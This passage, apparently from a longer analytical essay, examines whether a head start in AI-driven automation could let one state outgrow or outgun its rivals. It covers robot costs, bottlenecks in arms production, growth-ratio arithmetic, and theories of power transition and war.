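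Price is a smaller obstacle. Chan reports that Chinese humanoids cost $46,000 on average in 2025, according to the bank Morgan Stanley, and that some sold for less than $6,000. According to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing*, the manufacturer Unitree earned 868 million yuan from humanoids in 2025 and shipped more than 5,500 of them, or about $23,000 each. Some robots already cost less than the $30,000 that Binder assumed, but he also assumed that robots at that price could replace human workers.

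Current AI can guide robots through sorting, inspection and moving materials in orderly settings where the task changes little. It cannot yet handle varied work for long periods without human help, and The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing* lists reliability and dexterity among the remaining problems. In many of the demonstrations companies publicise, a person pilots the robot remotely. Grant-Chapman and colleagues think the leading Chinese firms are years away from true autonomy at best.

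### What lights-out factories still need people for

A lights-out or "dark" factory has so few people on the production floor that it could run with the lights off. Xiaomi's phone plant in Beijing, which opened in 2024, can make 10 million phones a year. Xiaomi claims it has automated 81 percent of the production line, but according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*, people still supervise and maintain the machines.

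A Philips plant in the Netherlands makes electric shavers with 128 robot arms and nine employees. According to La Gaceta's *A oscuras y sin empleados*, the employees' remaining jobs are to check the quality of finished shavers, repair or recalibrate arms that fail, and reprogram the line whenever Philips introduces a new model.

The same article describes a factory in Japan where the manufacturer FANUC uses its own robots to assemble new ones. The factory can run for 30 days without people and is probably the closest existing thing to a factory that builds factories, although assembly is only one of the steps.

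The remaining human jobs would be especially important in an arms build-up. A government that wanted to convert a phone factory to make drones would need engineers to redesign the line, reprogram the robots and find out why the first drones failed. If the phone factory were already a dark factory, the new line would be cheap to run once it worked, but the changeover wouldn't be much faster.

### Arms production since 2022

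The fastest recent expansions have been in drones. In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky promised that Ukraine would make a million drones in 2024, and Ukrainian officials later put that year's total at about 2.2 million. Most were small, short-range aircraft that workshops assembled from commercial motors, cameras and circuit boards. Russia bought its first Shahed-136 long-range attack drones from Iran in 2022 and then built a factory to make its own version. By July 2025 Russia was launching about 6,000 long-range drones a month, including decoys, according to the Ukrainian air force.

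These figures come from a government at war, which has reasons to advertise its own output and the threat it faces. Launches also differ from production, because Russia could stockpile drones and fire them later. But Russia could not have launched thousands a month for long without making them at a similar rate.

American factories made about 14,000 large artillery shells a month in early 2022 and about 40,000 a month in 2025. The US Army had planned to reach 100,000 a month by October 2025.

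China has expanded its nuclear forces in peacetime. The US Defense Department estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024, which implies a doubling about every two and a half years. The department's estimate of Chinese intercontinental missiles rose from about 100 to about 400 over roughly the same period. US naval intelligence has estimated that Chinese shipyards can build over 200 times as much tonnage as American ones. Most of that capacity goes to merchant ships, so the estimate is better evidence of China's latent power than of how many warships the country could launch in a year.

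### The American attempt at precise mass

The United States is trying to copy the drone surge while it rebuilds its stocks of more complex weapons. The fullest account of this effort is *Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026), by a study group at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The group writes that the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026 severely depleted American stocks of air-defence interceptors and precision-guided munitions, and it expects replacements to take years.

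Doshi and colleagues ask what the United States could add to its forces within two years because, they say, China's leaders want to be able to seize Taiwan by 2027. They propose precise mass, which means making and using very large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons such as one-way attack drones. They argue that submarines, fighter jets and advanced missiles will still matter, but that manufacturers can't make enough of them within two years.

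Doshi and colleagues' main example is LUCAS, an American drone that copies the basic design of the Shahed-136. It costs $35,000, flies about 2,000 kilometres and carries 50 to 150 kilograms. American forces used a small number of these drones against Iran. Doshi and colleagues want the Pentagon to order large quantities immediately and divide the work among several manufacturers, as the government did with standardised cargo ships in the Second World War.

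A separate Pentagon programme aims to buy 300,000 short-range drones and bring the price down to $2,300 each. At that price the order would cost $690 million, well within the programme's $1 billion budget. Congress has also set aside at least $7.7 billion to expand precise mass soon, which would in principle pay for 220,000 LUCAS drones. But when Doshi and colleagues published their report in August 2026, the Pentagon had spent less than 10 percent of the precise-mass money in the 2025 budget law. They attribute the delay partly to a government shutdown and disputes within the administration.

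Ukraine's experience may not transfer well to a war over Taiwan. A drone that flies a few kilometres is useful along a land front, but in the Pacific an army would have to get it across an ocean and launch it from somewhere that survives Chinese attacks. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that the Pacific requires some different weapons. Their study group included people from Anduril and Saronic, which make autonomous weapons and stand to gain from larger orders, although the authors alone are responsible for the report.

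### Why some weapons take years

A weapon needs many parts, and the scarcest one sets the rate of production:

finished missiles per month = the smallest number among the motors, seekers, warheads and airframes available

A seeker is the sensor that guides a missile to its target. If suppliers deliver 100 motors, 80 seekers and 150 warheads a month, and airframes are plentiful, a factory can finish only 80 missiles a month. Doubling the supply of seekers raises output only to 100, because motors then run out.

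An expansion begins with a contract. Companies are reluctant to build a production line and train workers for an order that Congress might cancel the next year, so Doshi and colleagues recommend five-year commitments. The military must also decide exactly what it wants, which has traditionally taken several years. A recent law directs the Pentagon to decide within months for urgent weapons. Under the normal budget process, a drone that the Pentagon chose in 2026 would enter large-scale production in late 2027 or 2028, with deliveries around 2030.

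The manufacturer then has to test the weapon. New missiles need time in wind tunnels and on firing ranges, which are both in short supply. When a manufacturer changes a part's supplier, the military usually has to approve the replacement, which discourages firms from adding suppliers quickly. A proven design such as LUCAS avoids much of this testing and approval.

Explosives require chemical plants that have few civilian uses. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s, and in late 2024 the Army ordered a new plant that it expected to open in 2028. Doshi and colleagues point to CL-20, a more powerful explosive that nobody in the United States yet makes at scale. Cheap drones need explosives too. Arming 100,000 LUCAS drones would take 10,000 tonnes of warheads if each drone carried 100 kilograms.

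Rocket motor production is harder to expand. Workers mix a solid propellant, pour it into a casing, let it harden and inspect it for cracks that could make the motor explode. The same few factories make motors for many kinds of missile, so a shortage can hold up several weapons at once. Doshi and colleagues recommend that the government pay directly for automation, tools and test equipment on these production lines, because the companies often have too little financial incentive to do so themselves. A drone with a propeller needs no rocket motor to reach its target, which is one reason Russia and Ukraine could expand drone production so quickly.

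Skilled labour is also scarce. A company can train someone to assemble a small drone fairly quickly, but it takes much longer to train a submarine welder or an engineer who can diagnose a faulty seeker. Many specialised parts come from small suppliers that can't easily borrow to expand, and losing one of them could stop a production line.

Arms factories need minerals and other materials that may come from a rival. Carbon fibre, microelectronics and the chemicals used in explosives can take months to arrive. Doshi and colleagues propose stockpiling them and paying firms to find a second domestic supplier. They doubt that current investments will yield enough critical materials for a war in 2027 or 2028.

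### Which limits automation would lift

The table shows which of these limits would disappear and which would remain if robots that could do any manual job were plentiful.

| Limit | What automation could speed up | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled labour | Machining, welding, assembly and inspection, at all hours | Very little |
| Explosives | Building and running more chemical plants | Safe distances between buildings, supplies of raw chemicals |
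| Rocket motors | Making casings and moulds, inspecting finished motors | The time propellant takes to harden |
| Testing | Design, simulation and analysis of results | Flight tests and space on firing ranges |
| Contracts | Drafting and reviewing documents | Political decisions about money and risk |
| Minerals | Mining, refining and recycling | Geology and foreign control of supplies |

A missile manufacturer might need 6 months to get a contract, 18 months to build and equip a new line, and 6 months to test what it makes, for a total of 30 months. These figures are invented but plausible. If robots cut the building work to 4 months, the project would still take 16 months, so it would go only about twice as fast even though construction went more than four times as fast.

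Some of the remaining limits would delay production without restricting how much a state could eventually make. If propellant takes two weeks to harden, a factory with ten times as many moulds still waits two weeks for its first rocket motors, but afterwards it produces ten times as many. Flight tests mainly delay new designs, so a state could expand production of weapons it had already tested. Governments can also change their procurement rules quickly when they are frightened enough.

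Minerals could restrict production for longer. Robots might open new mines and refineries, but a state could still lack an ore, and a rival could refuse to sell it. The state would then have to rely on stockpiles, buy from other countries or design weapons that use other materials. Shortages would matter less for a country that already refines most of the materials it needs.

An automated arms industry would probably produce many more drones than submarines at first, because drones use commercial parts, their designs change little between factories, and a failure costs thousands of dollars instead of billions. A state could increase its stock of drones many times over while its fleet of large warships barely grew, and a rival that judged the state's strength by ships and aircraft would underestimate it.

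## Could a head start in automation make one state dominant?

Suppose two states have economies of the same size and use the same technology, but one automates its industry L years before the other. If output in each state doubles every T years from the day it automates, then once both are growing:

leader's output / follower's output = 2^(L/T)

If output doubles every year, a state with a two-year lead doubles its output twice before the follower starts, so it produces four times as much, the figure Binder gives. It then adds more factories each year than the follower, but the ratio stays the same. The leader's output goes from 4 to 8 to 16 while the follower's goes from 1 to 2 to 4.

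The table gives the ratio for other leads and doubling times.

| Leader's head start | Output doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 16 | 4 | 2.0 |

If the states differ in size, the calculation also has to include the ratio of the leader's starting output to the follower's. If output doubles every year, a state with a quarter of its rival's output would need a two-year lead just to draw level.

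A lead would be worth less in the early years. Binder expects the economy as a whole to take several years to double for the first time. If that took four years, a state two years ahead would finish its first doubling when its rival was halfway through, and would then produce only about 1.4 times as much. Its output would approach four times its rival's only once both economies were doubling every year.

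If growth accelerates, the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's keeps rising. Suppose the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every three doublings, as in the earlier example of robots. Three years after automating, a leader with a two-year lead is four times as large as the follower. Two years later, the leader has grown 256-fold since automating and the follower 8-fold, so the ratio is 32 to 1. If growth slows, perhaps because resources run short, the follower catches up.

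L is hard to estimate. No state has AI that can replace human labour, so nobody knows how long after the first state a second would get it.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could grow until it produced more than 99 percent of world output. Davidson thinks the country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without attacking anyone, though he calls his conclusions tentative.

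His first argument assumes that growth accelerates as output rises. He models each country's output as

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. Under this equation a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent, the leader is 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but those years become worth more. Once output doubles every two years, they are worth seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower.

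The argument fails if growth stays steady, as it does in Binder's calculation with fixed production methods. The equation also gives infinite output at a finite date, so it can describe only part of any real growth path. The main evidence for accelerating growth is learning curves, such as the one for solar panels. But solar panels got cheaper for buyers everywhere, not only in the countries that produced the most. If robots followed the same pattern, a small country's growth would speed up nearly as much as a large one's.

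Davidson himself raises trade as an objection. Countries that trade freely share machines and ideas, so the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast they grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries producing the other three-quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

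Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, and a similar eightfold gain on the rest of the world would give the United States about 72 percent, or China about two-thirds. The comparison is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries and ended far below half. A coalition has a better chance. Davidson's rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent of world output, though the coalition would lose its majority if Australia left.

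No country makes everything it needs to grow. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on suppliers in many other countries. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would greatly reduce output, and imagines it falling to a third everywhere. The leader would still produce most of the world's output, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about 19 months. He thinks a gradual withdrawal from trade is more plausible. However, the losses might be unequal. If the leader had no substitute for ASML's machines and its rivals could still buy them, its share of world output could fall below half.

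Davidson finds the spread of technology a harder objection to answer. A follower can copy what the leader had to invent, which helped Japan and later China grow faster than the United States. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Foreign customers can take apart a robot they bought, and foreign developers can train their own AI on the output of a model they pay to use. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to forbid its companies from making many profitable sales.

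Much of the new industry might also grow up abroad. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would profit from directing workers in, say, German factories. Those factories would then make the first advanced robots, which would build the next generation nearby. American companies might still collect much of the profit, but the factories would be on German territory.

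Espionage would spread technology too, and Davidson thinks spies and hackers are hard to stop. Automation might make spying harder, since a laboratory run by AI would have few people for a foreign agency to recruit. But a thief who copied the AI would get all of its skills at once.

Copying takes time, and the delay matters more as growth gets faster. If a follower needs two years to take apart a foreign robot and start making its own version, the leader's industrial capacity doubles twice in that time at one doubling a year, and eight times at one doubling a quarter. Followers could keep up only by copying faster too. They might do this with AI nearly as good as the leader's, but not with human engineers working at their present speed.

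Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also attempt it. Otherwise, companies would want to sell abroad, and many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies.

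The same thing could happen within a coalition. Once countries with 51 percent of the world economy had outgrown the other 49 percent, those with most of the coalition's output could outgrow the remaining members. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could prevent this. That might not reassure America's allies, since the United States alone would account for about half of the coalition's output.

His second argument is about resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system could have a far larger economy than any country confined to the Earth. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of these resources. If it couldn't, expanding into space would not increase its lead, but it could make the lead permanent. Without new resources,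 the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and other countries would catch up. Industry on that scale in space is much further off than automated factories, so this argument has little bearing on a transition that takes a few years.

Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. This is a large omission, because the leader would probably need years to produce more than half of world output and would have to restrict trade openly during that time. It would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons, however large its economy became.

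### Small states with energy and robots

The head-start formula also gives the lead that a small state would need. To catch up with a rival whose output is R times its own, it would have to automate

L = T × log₂(R)

years earlier. With a hundredth of its rival's output and yearly doubling, it would need a lead of 6.6 years. With a doubling every six months, it would need 3.3 years. A large rival is unlikely to wait that long unless regulation or a shortage of chips holds it back.

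Davidson does a similar calculation for a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. He supposes the company has $1 trillion of physical capital, the rest of the world has $400 trillion, and the monopoly will last another nine months. To overtake everyone else, the company would have to double its capital every month. Davidson initially thought growth that fast was unlikely soon after AGI arrived. He later found it more plausible because AI might have improved a great deal by the time the nine months began. The same calculation applies to a small state trying to outgrow the world during a short lead.

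Outgunning a neighbour is a more modest goal than dominance. Binder argues that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base once they no longer need workers to run it. Their governments might also find it easier to arm. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some leverage over them. Binder expects full automation to weaken that leverage, as oil revenue already has in some countries.

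A state with a head start in automation would probably build drones as its first large arsenal. A million drones at $35,000 each, the price of the American LUCAS drone, would cost $35 billion. That is 7 percent of annual output for a rich country of ten million people that produces $500 billion a year. Such a country could arguably afford the drones today, but it would struggle to find people to build, store and launch them. Robots could take over most of this work. The state would still need a large supply of explosives, and drones alone could not occupy a neighbour's territory.

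A small state's first obstacle could be access to AI. Pruet and colleagues note that if the most important AI capabilities require far more investment than anyone has made so far, only the United States and perhaps China could develop them. A small state would then have to rent its AI from a foreign company, whose government could cut off the service. It would also have to import chips and machine tools until it could make its own.

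Energy and geography could also hold a small state back. An oil state would eventually need another source of power, because rapid growth would use up the cheap oil. Large solar farms need land that small states often lack. Small states' factories, power stations and ports also tend to be close together, and a neighbour could bomb or blockade them before the build-up had gone far. A powerful ally could offer protection, but would then have some say over what the state built. Automation therefore seems more likely to let a small state upset a regional balance than to make it dominant worldwide.

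### Spreading automation through an economy

The country that invents a technology may not gain the most from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, throughout their economies. Reviewing the book in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz (2024) draws the lesson that no single country can monopolise such a technology.

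Japan's experience with computers is one of Ding's main cases. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, he argues that Japan was good at innovation but the United States used computers more widely because it had a broader base of software engineers and computer scientists. Japan never made the great-power transition many had expected. In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding says the United States is also better placed than China to train the people who would spread AI, and he recommends that governments support training through community colleges and skill certificates.

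AI that could replace human labour would weaken this argument, because a country short of engineers could run more copies of the AI. Binder expects AGI to spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or railways. He adds that a few years' delay hardly matters when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen. In a race between states, though, a few years could decide who leads. If the inventor takes d years longer than its rival to get AI into its factories, the ratio becomes

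2^((L − d)/T)

If output doubles every year, a country that develops the AI one year before its rival but takes two years longer to spread it ends up a year behind, with half its rival's output. AI could train workers and redesign factories, but people would still decide on permits, power lines and liability for accidents. Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it would therefore still matter, even if his emphasis on human skills did not.

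### Whether authoritarian states would build faster

In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to build industry. They might do so mainly because they can hold down consumption and reinvest more. Suppose a democracy automates two years before an authoritarian rival of the same size, but reinvests only half its output, which doubles every 20 months. The authoritarian state reinvests everything, and its output doubles every 12 months. When the authoritarian state starts automating, the democracy's output is 2.3 times as large, but three years later the two are equal.

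An authoritarian government could also overrule people who object to a new mine or power line. It might have less trouble stopping its companies from selling technology abroad, as Davidson's outgrowing argument requires.

This example exaggerates the advantage, because no government can reinvest everything and still feed its people. In Binder's model, reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output would not speed up the early build-up. A democracy that felt threatened might reinvest nearly that much, given how much the United States spent on the Second World War.

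Central planning is another possible weakness. A listener to Forethought's podcast commented that AI might be able to do the calculations now done through market prices, but would still struggle to find out what people want and what they would pay for it. This objection applies more to consumer goods than to an arms build-up, where the government is the customer. But planners would still need accurate figures from factories, and officials whose careers depend on meeting targets have reason to exaggerate.

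Authoritarian states could therefore plausibly have an advantage after the early build-up, but its size would depend mainly on how much democracies chose to reinvest. Democracies also have richer allies, as Davidson's coalition figures show.

### What is left over for weapons

Output is a poor measure of power if a state has already committed most of it. A populous country, for example, has to feed, house and police its people before it can spend on anything else. Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that most calculations of power are misleading because they rely on gross indicators such as population and GDP. He proposes subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets, which reveals weaknesses in countries such as China.

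Advanced AI would weaken part of this argument. A country could expand its workforce with robots, which need power and repairs but no schools or pensions, so less of the extra output would go to supporting the workforce. But fast growth would also use up output. An economy expanding at the von Neumann rate reinvests everything it makes, leaving nothing for weapons.

Suppose two automated states each start out producing 100 units a year, with no consumption. State A reinvests everything and doubles its output every 12 months. State B spends half its output on weapons and doubles its output every 20 months. After three years, B has built about 300 units of weapons and A none, but A now produces 800 units a year and B only about 350. If both then switched entirely to weapons, A's arsenal would overtake B's in about eight months.

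Real factories could not switch that completely, since a plant designed to make machine tools can't immediately start making missiles. A would also be almost defenceless for three years, so few governments would risk adopting its policy in full. The leader in output might therefore have the weaker armed forces during much of the transition. Net resources would still be a better guide than total output, but they would have to account for what a state needs to keep growing.

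### Copying advanced weapons

More factories do not automatically give a state better weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), the security researchers Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that they are much harder to copy than they used to be, and that this outweighs the help imitators get from globalisation and better communications. They therefore dispute the common view that rising states can close a military gap cheaply by copying the leader. They support their argument by comparing the British-German naval rivalry of 1890 to 1915 with China's efforts to build a stealth fighter.

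The interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019) explains why stolen designs are hard to use. They may be incomplete or out of date, and they may not explain how to make a particular material or fit the parts together. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, learned by engineers and workers through experience and never written down. Small errors, such as impurities in a turbine blade or cooling holes of slightly the wrong diameter, can be disastrous. Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than 20 billion dollars on them in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

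Their argument applies best to the most complex weapons. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that much of the military technology that spreads between countries is considerably easier to master. Drones have since strengthened this objection. Ukraine began making them by the million a few years after Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had almost faded away. A state with a large lead in output could therefore overwhelm a rival with simple weapons even if it couldn't copy the rival's best aircraft.

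AI could make tacit knowledge, which workers gain from experience, easier to steal. Writing in War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former US Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." But if robots did the work, their software and records would contain much of this knowledge. Gilli and Gilli partly accept this point for 3D printing, which requires manufacturers to write down technical details and might make some components easier to reproduce. A spy who copied the software for an automated engine factory might get far more than a blueprint. The spy's country would still need the right machines and materials, and would have to test whether the engines worked.

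AI could also help the leader stay ahead in the quality of its technology. Forethought's podcast outline suggests that a state with twice its rival's GDP could have a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure presumably reflects the past, when output took roughly 30 years to double and technology improved over the same period. But an economy can also double by building more of the same factories, as it does in Binder's basic calculation. The American economy is several times the size of Germany's, yet German technology is not decades behind. A lead in output would bring a technological lead of that size only if AI also accelerated weapons research.

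### Learning to use them

A military also has to change to use new weapons well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a state's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on how much money the innovation requires and how much the organisation has to change. Cheap drones may still require a lot of reorganisation. A navy built around crewed ships would have to move money and careers away from them, and most of its senior officers rose through the existing system.

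Automation would weaken the financial part of Horowitz's theory, since few innovations would be too expensive for a state that could make weapons cheaply. The organisational part would probably hold for longer. AI could plan supplies, write training programmes, test tactics in simulated battles and replace many of the people who would otherwise need retraining. But officers and politicians would have to decide how far to trust it, and a government might refuse to let machines choose targets.

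Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a country could put AI to use by estimating how long it would need to bring national computing capacity into service after its government decides to use it for an emergency. A state might have far more computers than its rival and still be slower in a crisis because private companies own them and use them for other work. The same could be true of robots. If the leading state's robots were spread among thousands of firms, each with its own software and contracts, a smaller rival that had already assigned its robots to military work might produce more weapons in the first months.

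## What do theories of power transition say about speed?

Political scientists developed theories of power transition by studying industrialisation, which changed the relative strength of states over decades. A state would need AI that can replace human labour to outgrow a much larger rival in three years, and such AI does not yet exist. The theories disagree about who starts a war and when, so they have different implications for a transition that fast.

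### Organski's dissatisfied challenger

A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He described the international system as a pyramid, with the dominant state at the top, a few great powers just below it and weaker states further down. The dominant state and its supporters set the rules and get most of the benefits. In *The War Ledger* (1981), Organski and Kugler explain that a state that grows strong after others have set the rules usually gets only a small share of the benefits. If it keeps growing, it comes to feel entitled to more.

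Organski expected war when a challenger was dissatisfied, meaning that it wanted to change the international rules, and had reached parity, or roughly equal strength, with the dominant state. A weak state may be just as dissatisfied, but it has little chance of winning. A satisfied state may overtake the leader peacefully, as the United States overtook Britain.

In Organski's power transition theory, power shifts mainly because states develop at different times. A state has only potential power while it is poor, grows quickly as it industrialises, and slows down once its economy is modern. A populous latecomer can therefore overtake a state that industrialised earlier. Organski thought a fast rise was more dangerous than a slow one because it gave both sides less time to adjust.

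Organski and Kugler tested the theory on great powers between 1860 and 1975, using national product to measure power. They counted two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 percent of the stronger's product. Among the strongest states, there was no major war in the four cases where the sides were unequal, or in the six where they were equal but neither was overtaking the other. War broke out in five of the ten cases where one state was overtaking the other.

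This is some evidence that overtaking matters, but it reveals little about speed. Each case covered about twenty years, so a three-year transition and a fifteen-year one could have looked the same. Ten cases is also a small sample, and some of the pairs fought in the same world war.

The theory's account of timing is weak too. Organski at first expected the challenger to attack before it caught up, although a challenger that will soon be stronger seems to have good reason to wait. The data in *The War Ledger* suggested that war came after the challenger had caught up. *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts* (DiCicco and Levy, 1999) concludes that research on the theory has mostly made progress, but not on when these wars start, who starts them or what drives them.

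### Other accounts of who attacks

Balance-of-power theorists think that equal power keeps the peace and that a state attacks when it is clearly stronger. According to Organski and Kugler, these theorists treat each state's own resources as almost fixed, so that a state can gain much strength only by finding allies or splitting up its opponent's alliance. If one side pulls ahead, they expect threatened states to regroup until the two sides are roughly equal again.

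Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) focuses on the gap between a state's power and its privileges. A dominant state, or hegemon, makes rules that favour its own policies. NDU Press (2020) explains that these rules also make the system cheaper to police. When rivals grow faster than the hegemon, it keeps privileges it can no longer defend. A hegemonic war settles who will make the rules afterwards. Either side might start one, but the hegemon can instead give up some commitments. An essay on the website E-International Relations applies Gilpin's theory to China and the United States and expresses cautious optimism that the hegemon could cede its leading role in a region without a major war.

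Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argues that the dominant military power usually starts major wars, because it expects a deep and inevitable decline. It is most pessimistic when its rival has much greater latent power, since it then cannot hope to recover by arming or reforming its economy. If there are several great powers, it needs a large military lead before it attacks, because it may have to fight more than one of them, but if there are only two, it may attack even when they are about equal. One of Copeland's main cases is Germany in 1914, which had a very strong army but feared Russia's growth.

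### A three-year transition under each theory

Suppose a rising state starts with a quarter of the dominant state's output and overtakes it in three years. The table gives the most likely path to war under each theory.

| Theory | Who attacks | When | Over what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organski's power transition | The rising state | Around parity, in about the third year | Status and rules that the dominant state has not revised |
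| Balance of power | The rising state | Once it is clearly ahead, from about the fourth year | Control of weaker states |
| Gilpin's hegemonic war | Either | When the rising state's demands outrun concessions, perhaps before parity | Territory, influence and the right to make rules |
| Copeland's theory of decline | The dominant state | In the first or second year, while it is still ahead | The rival's future strength, including its factories |

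These dates assume that armed forces grow as fast as output. A state that put most of its output into new factories might catch up economically and still have far fewer weapons than its rival. Organski's challenger would then have to wait longer to fight. Copeland's theory would imply more danger, because the dominant state would keep its military lead while its rival's latent power grew far beyond its own. Germany believed it faced a similar threat from Russia in 1914, but the dominant state here would have much less time to act.

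However, the dominant state might not see its decline as inevitable. If it could build the same automated factories, it would probably do better to invest in them than to start a war. Its prospects would look much worse if the rival had AI that the dominant state could not copy in time, or controlled the dominant state's supply of chips.

Speed matters in Gilpin's theory because concessions take time. A hegemon could renegotiate trade rules, withdraw from distant bases and give its rival more say in international bodies over thirty years, but it might not finish even one of these changes in three.

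The dominant state could also be the first to automate, which would extend its lead. Organski's theory would imply a lower risk of war, because challengers would be further from parity. Balance-of-power theory would imply a higher risk, because the leader could overpower states that had no alliance strong enough to stop it. Under Copeland's theory, other great powers would have a motive to attack early, but they would lack the military superiority he thinks an attacker needs. The United States is home to several of the leading AI companies, so this possibility deserves as much attention as a challenger overtaking the dominant state.

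### Kim and Morrow's model

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), the political scientists Kim and Morrow use a mathematical model to find when a rising state and a declining state would each rather fight than wait. The rising state can demand a better share of whatever the two dispute, and the declining state can concede or resist. If they fight, the result fixes their shares for the rest of the transition. If the declining state concedes, it will have to keep conceding, because its position will keep getting worse.

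*War and Power*, a lecture from the mathematics department at Florida State University, works through a version of this model. Time runs from −1 at the start of the transition to 1 at the end, with parity at 0. A declining state that neither seeks nor avoids risk will resist until

t = 1 − √(12C/γ)

where C is the cost of war and γ is the growth rate of the rising state's power relative to its rival's. Suppose C is 0.05. If γ is 0.5, the declining state stops resisting at about −0.10, just before parity. If γ is 0.9, it resists until about 0.18, some time after parity. A steeper decline therefore makes it willing to fight for longer.

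Faster growth has the opposite effect on the rising state, making it less willing to fight. Kim and Morrow tried a range of plausible values in their model and found that the rising state is readier to fight if it grows more slowly, is less satisfied with its present share, expects war to be less damaging or is more willing to take risks. A fast-growing state gains more by waiting until its rival concedes without a fight. War breaks out in the model only if both sides are willing, so faster growth does not simply raise or lower the risk.

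The model cannot be applied directly to a three-year transition, because it measures time on a scale from −1 to 1 however many years the transition takes, and it leaves out everything that happens afterwards. The number of years affects how much a declining state loses by not fighting. Suppose the state could fight now and keep 60 percent of a disputed territory, but if it doesn't fight, its share will fall steadily from 60 to 40 percent by the end of the transition. Over a thirty-year transition, its share would average 10 percentage points less than if it had fought, which is equivalent to losing the whole territory for three years. Over a three-year transition, the loss would be equivalent to only 0.3 years.

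If the government considered only the transition period, it would have much less reason to fight over a fast transition than a slow one. But if it looked thirty years ahead in both cases, it would lose the equivalent of 5.7 years from the fast transition, because it would spend the remaining 27 years with the smaller share. Governments that fear permanent subordination presumably look that far ahead, so a faster transition would make war more attractive to them.

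Kim and Morrow also analysed past power shifts statistically and concluded that estimates of a state's strength should include support from its allies. Declining states tend to seek allies, so the real transition may come after the rising state has surpassed its rival's own strength. Their evidence supports the point about allies better than it supports any prediction about a three-year transition, because no great power in the historical record grew that fast.

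Kim and Morrow also doubt that power transitions directly cause the largest wars. They argue that a government that expected a long and bloody war would not start one, so large wars usually begin as small ones that other great powers join. The First World War began with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second World War with Germany's attack on Poland. If they are right, a rapid transition would be most dangerous where a local dispute could draw in several great powers.

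### Allison's sixteen cases

The best-known statistic about power transitions comes from Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017), which lists 16 cases from the past five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the Soviet Union and the United States during the Cold War, and Germany's rise relative to Britain and France since the 1990s.

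Some of these cases fit the definition badly. Allison counts Japan's war with the United States in 1941, although Japan's economy was several times smaller than the American one and was not about to overtake it. Germany, Britain and France were already allies when Germany reunified, so the peace between them is weak evidence about how rivals behave. Allison treats the First World War as a contest between a rising Germany and a ruling Britain, but the political scientist Joseph Nye objects that Germany's fear of a rising Russia was also a cause, which would make Germany the declining state in a second rivalry.

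The list might also exaggerate how often transitions lead to war, since historians write more about rivalries that ended violently. Even if Allison had a random sample of independent cases, 12 wars out of 16 would be consistent with a true rate from about 48 to 93 percent. The 75 percent figure is therefore much less precise than it looks, although changing a few cases would not show that transitions are safe.

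Allison's count provides almost no evidence about speed, because he does not compare fast transitions with slow ones. That comparison would require measuring how quickly each gap closed, which is difficult for the early cases and would also be difficult for an automated economy.

### Measuring power over time

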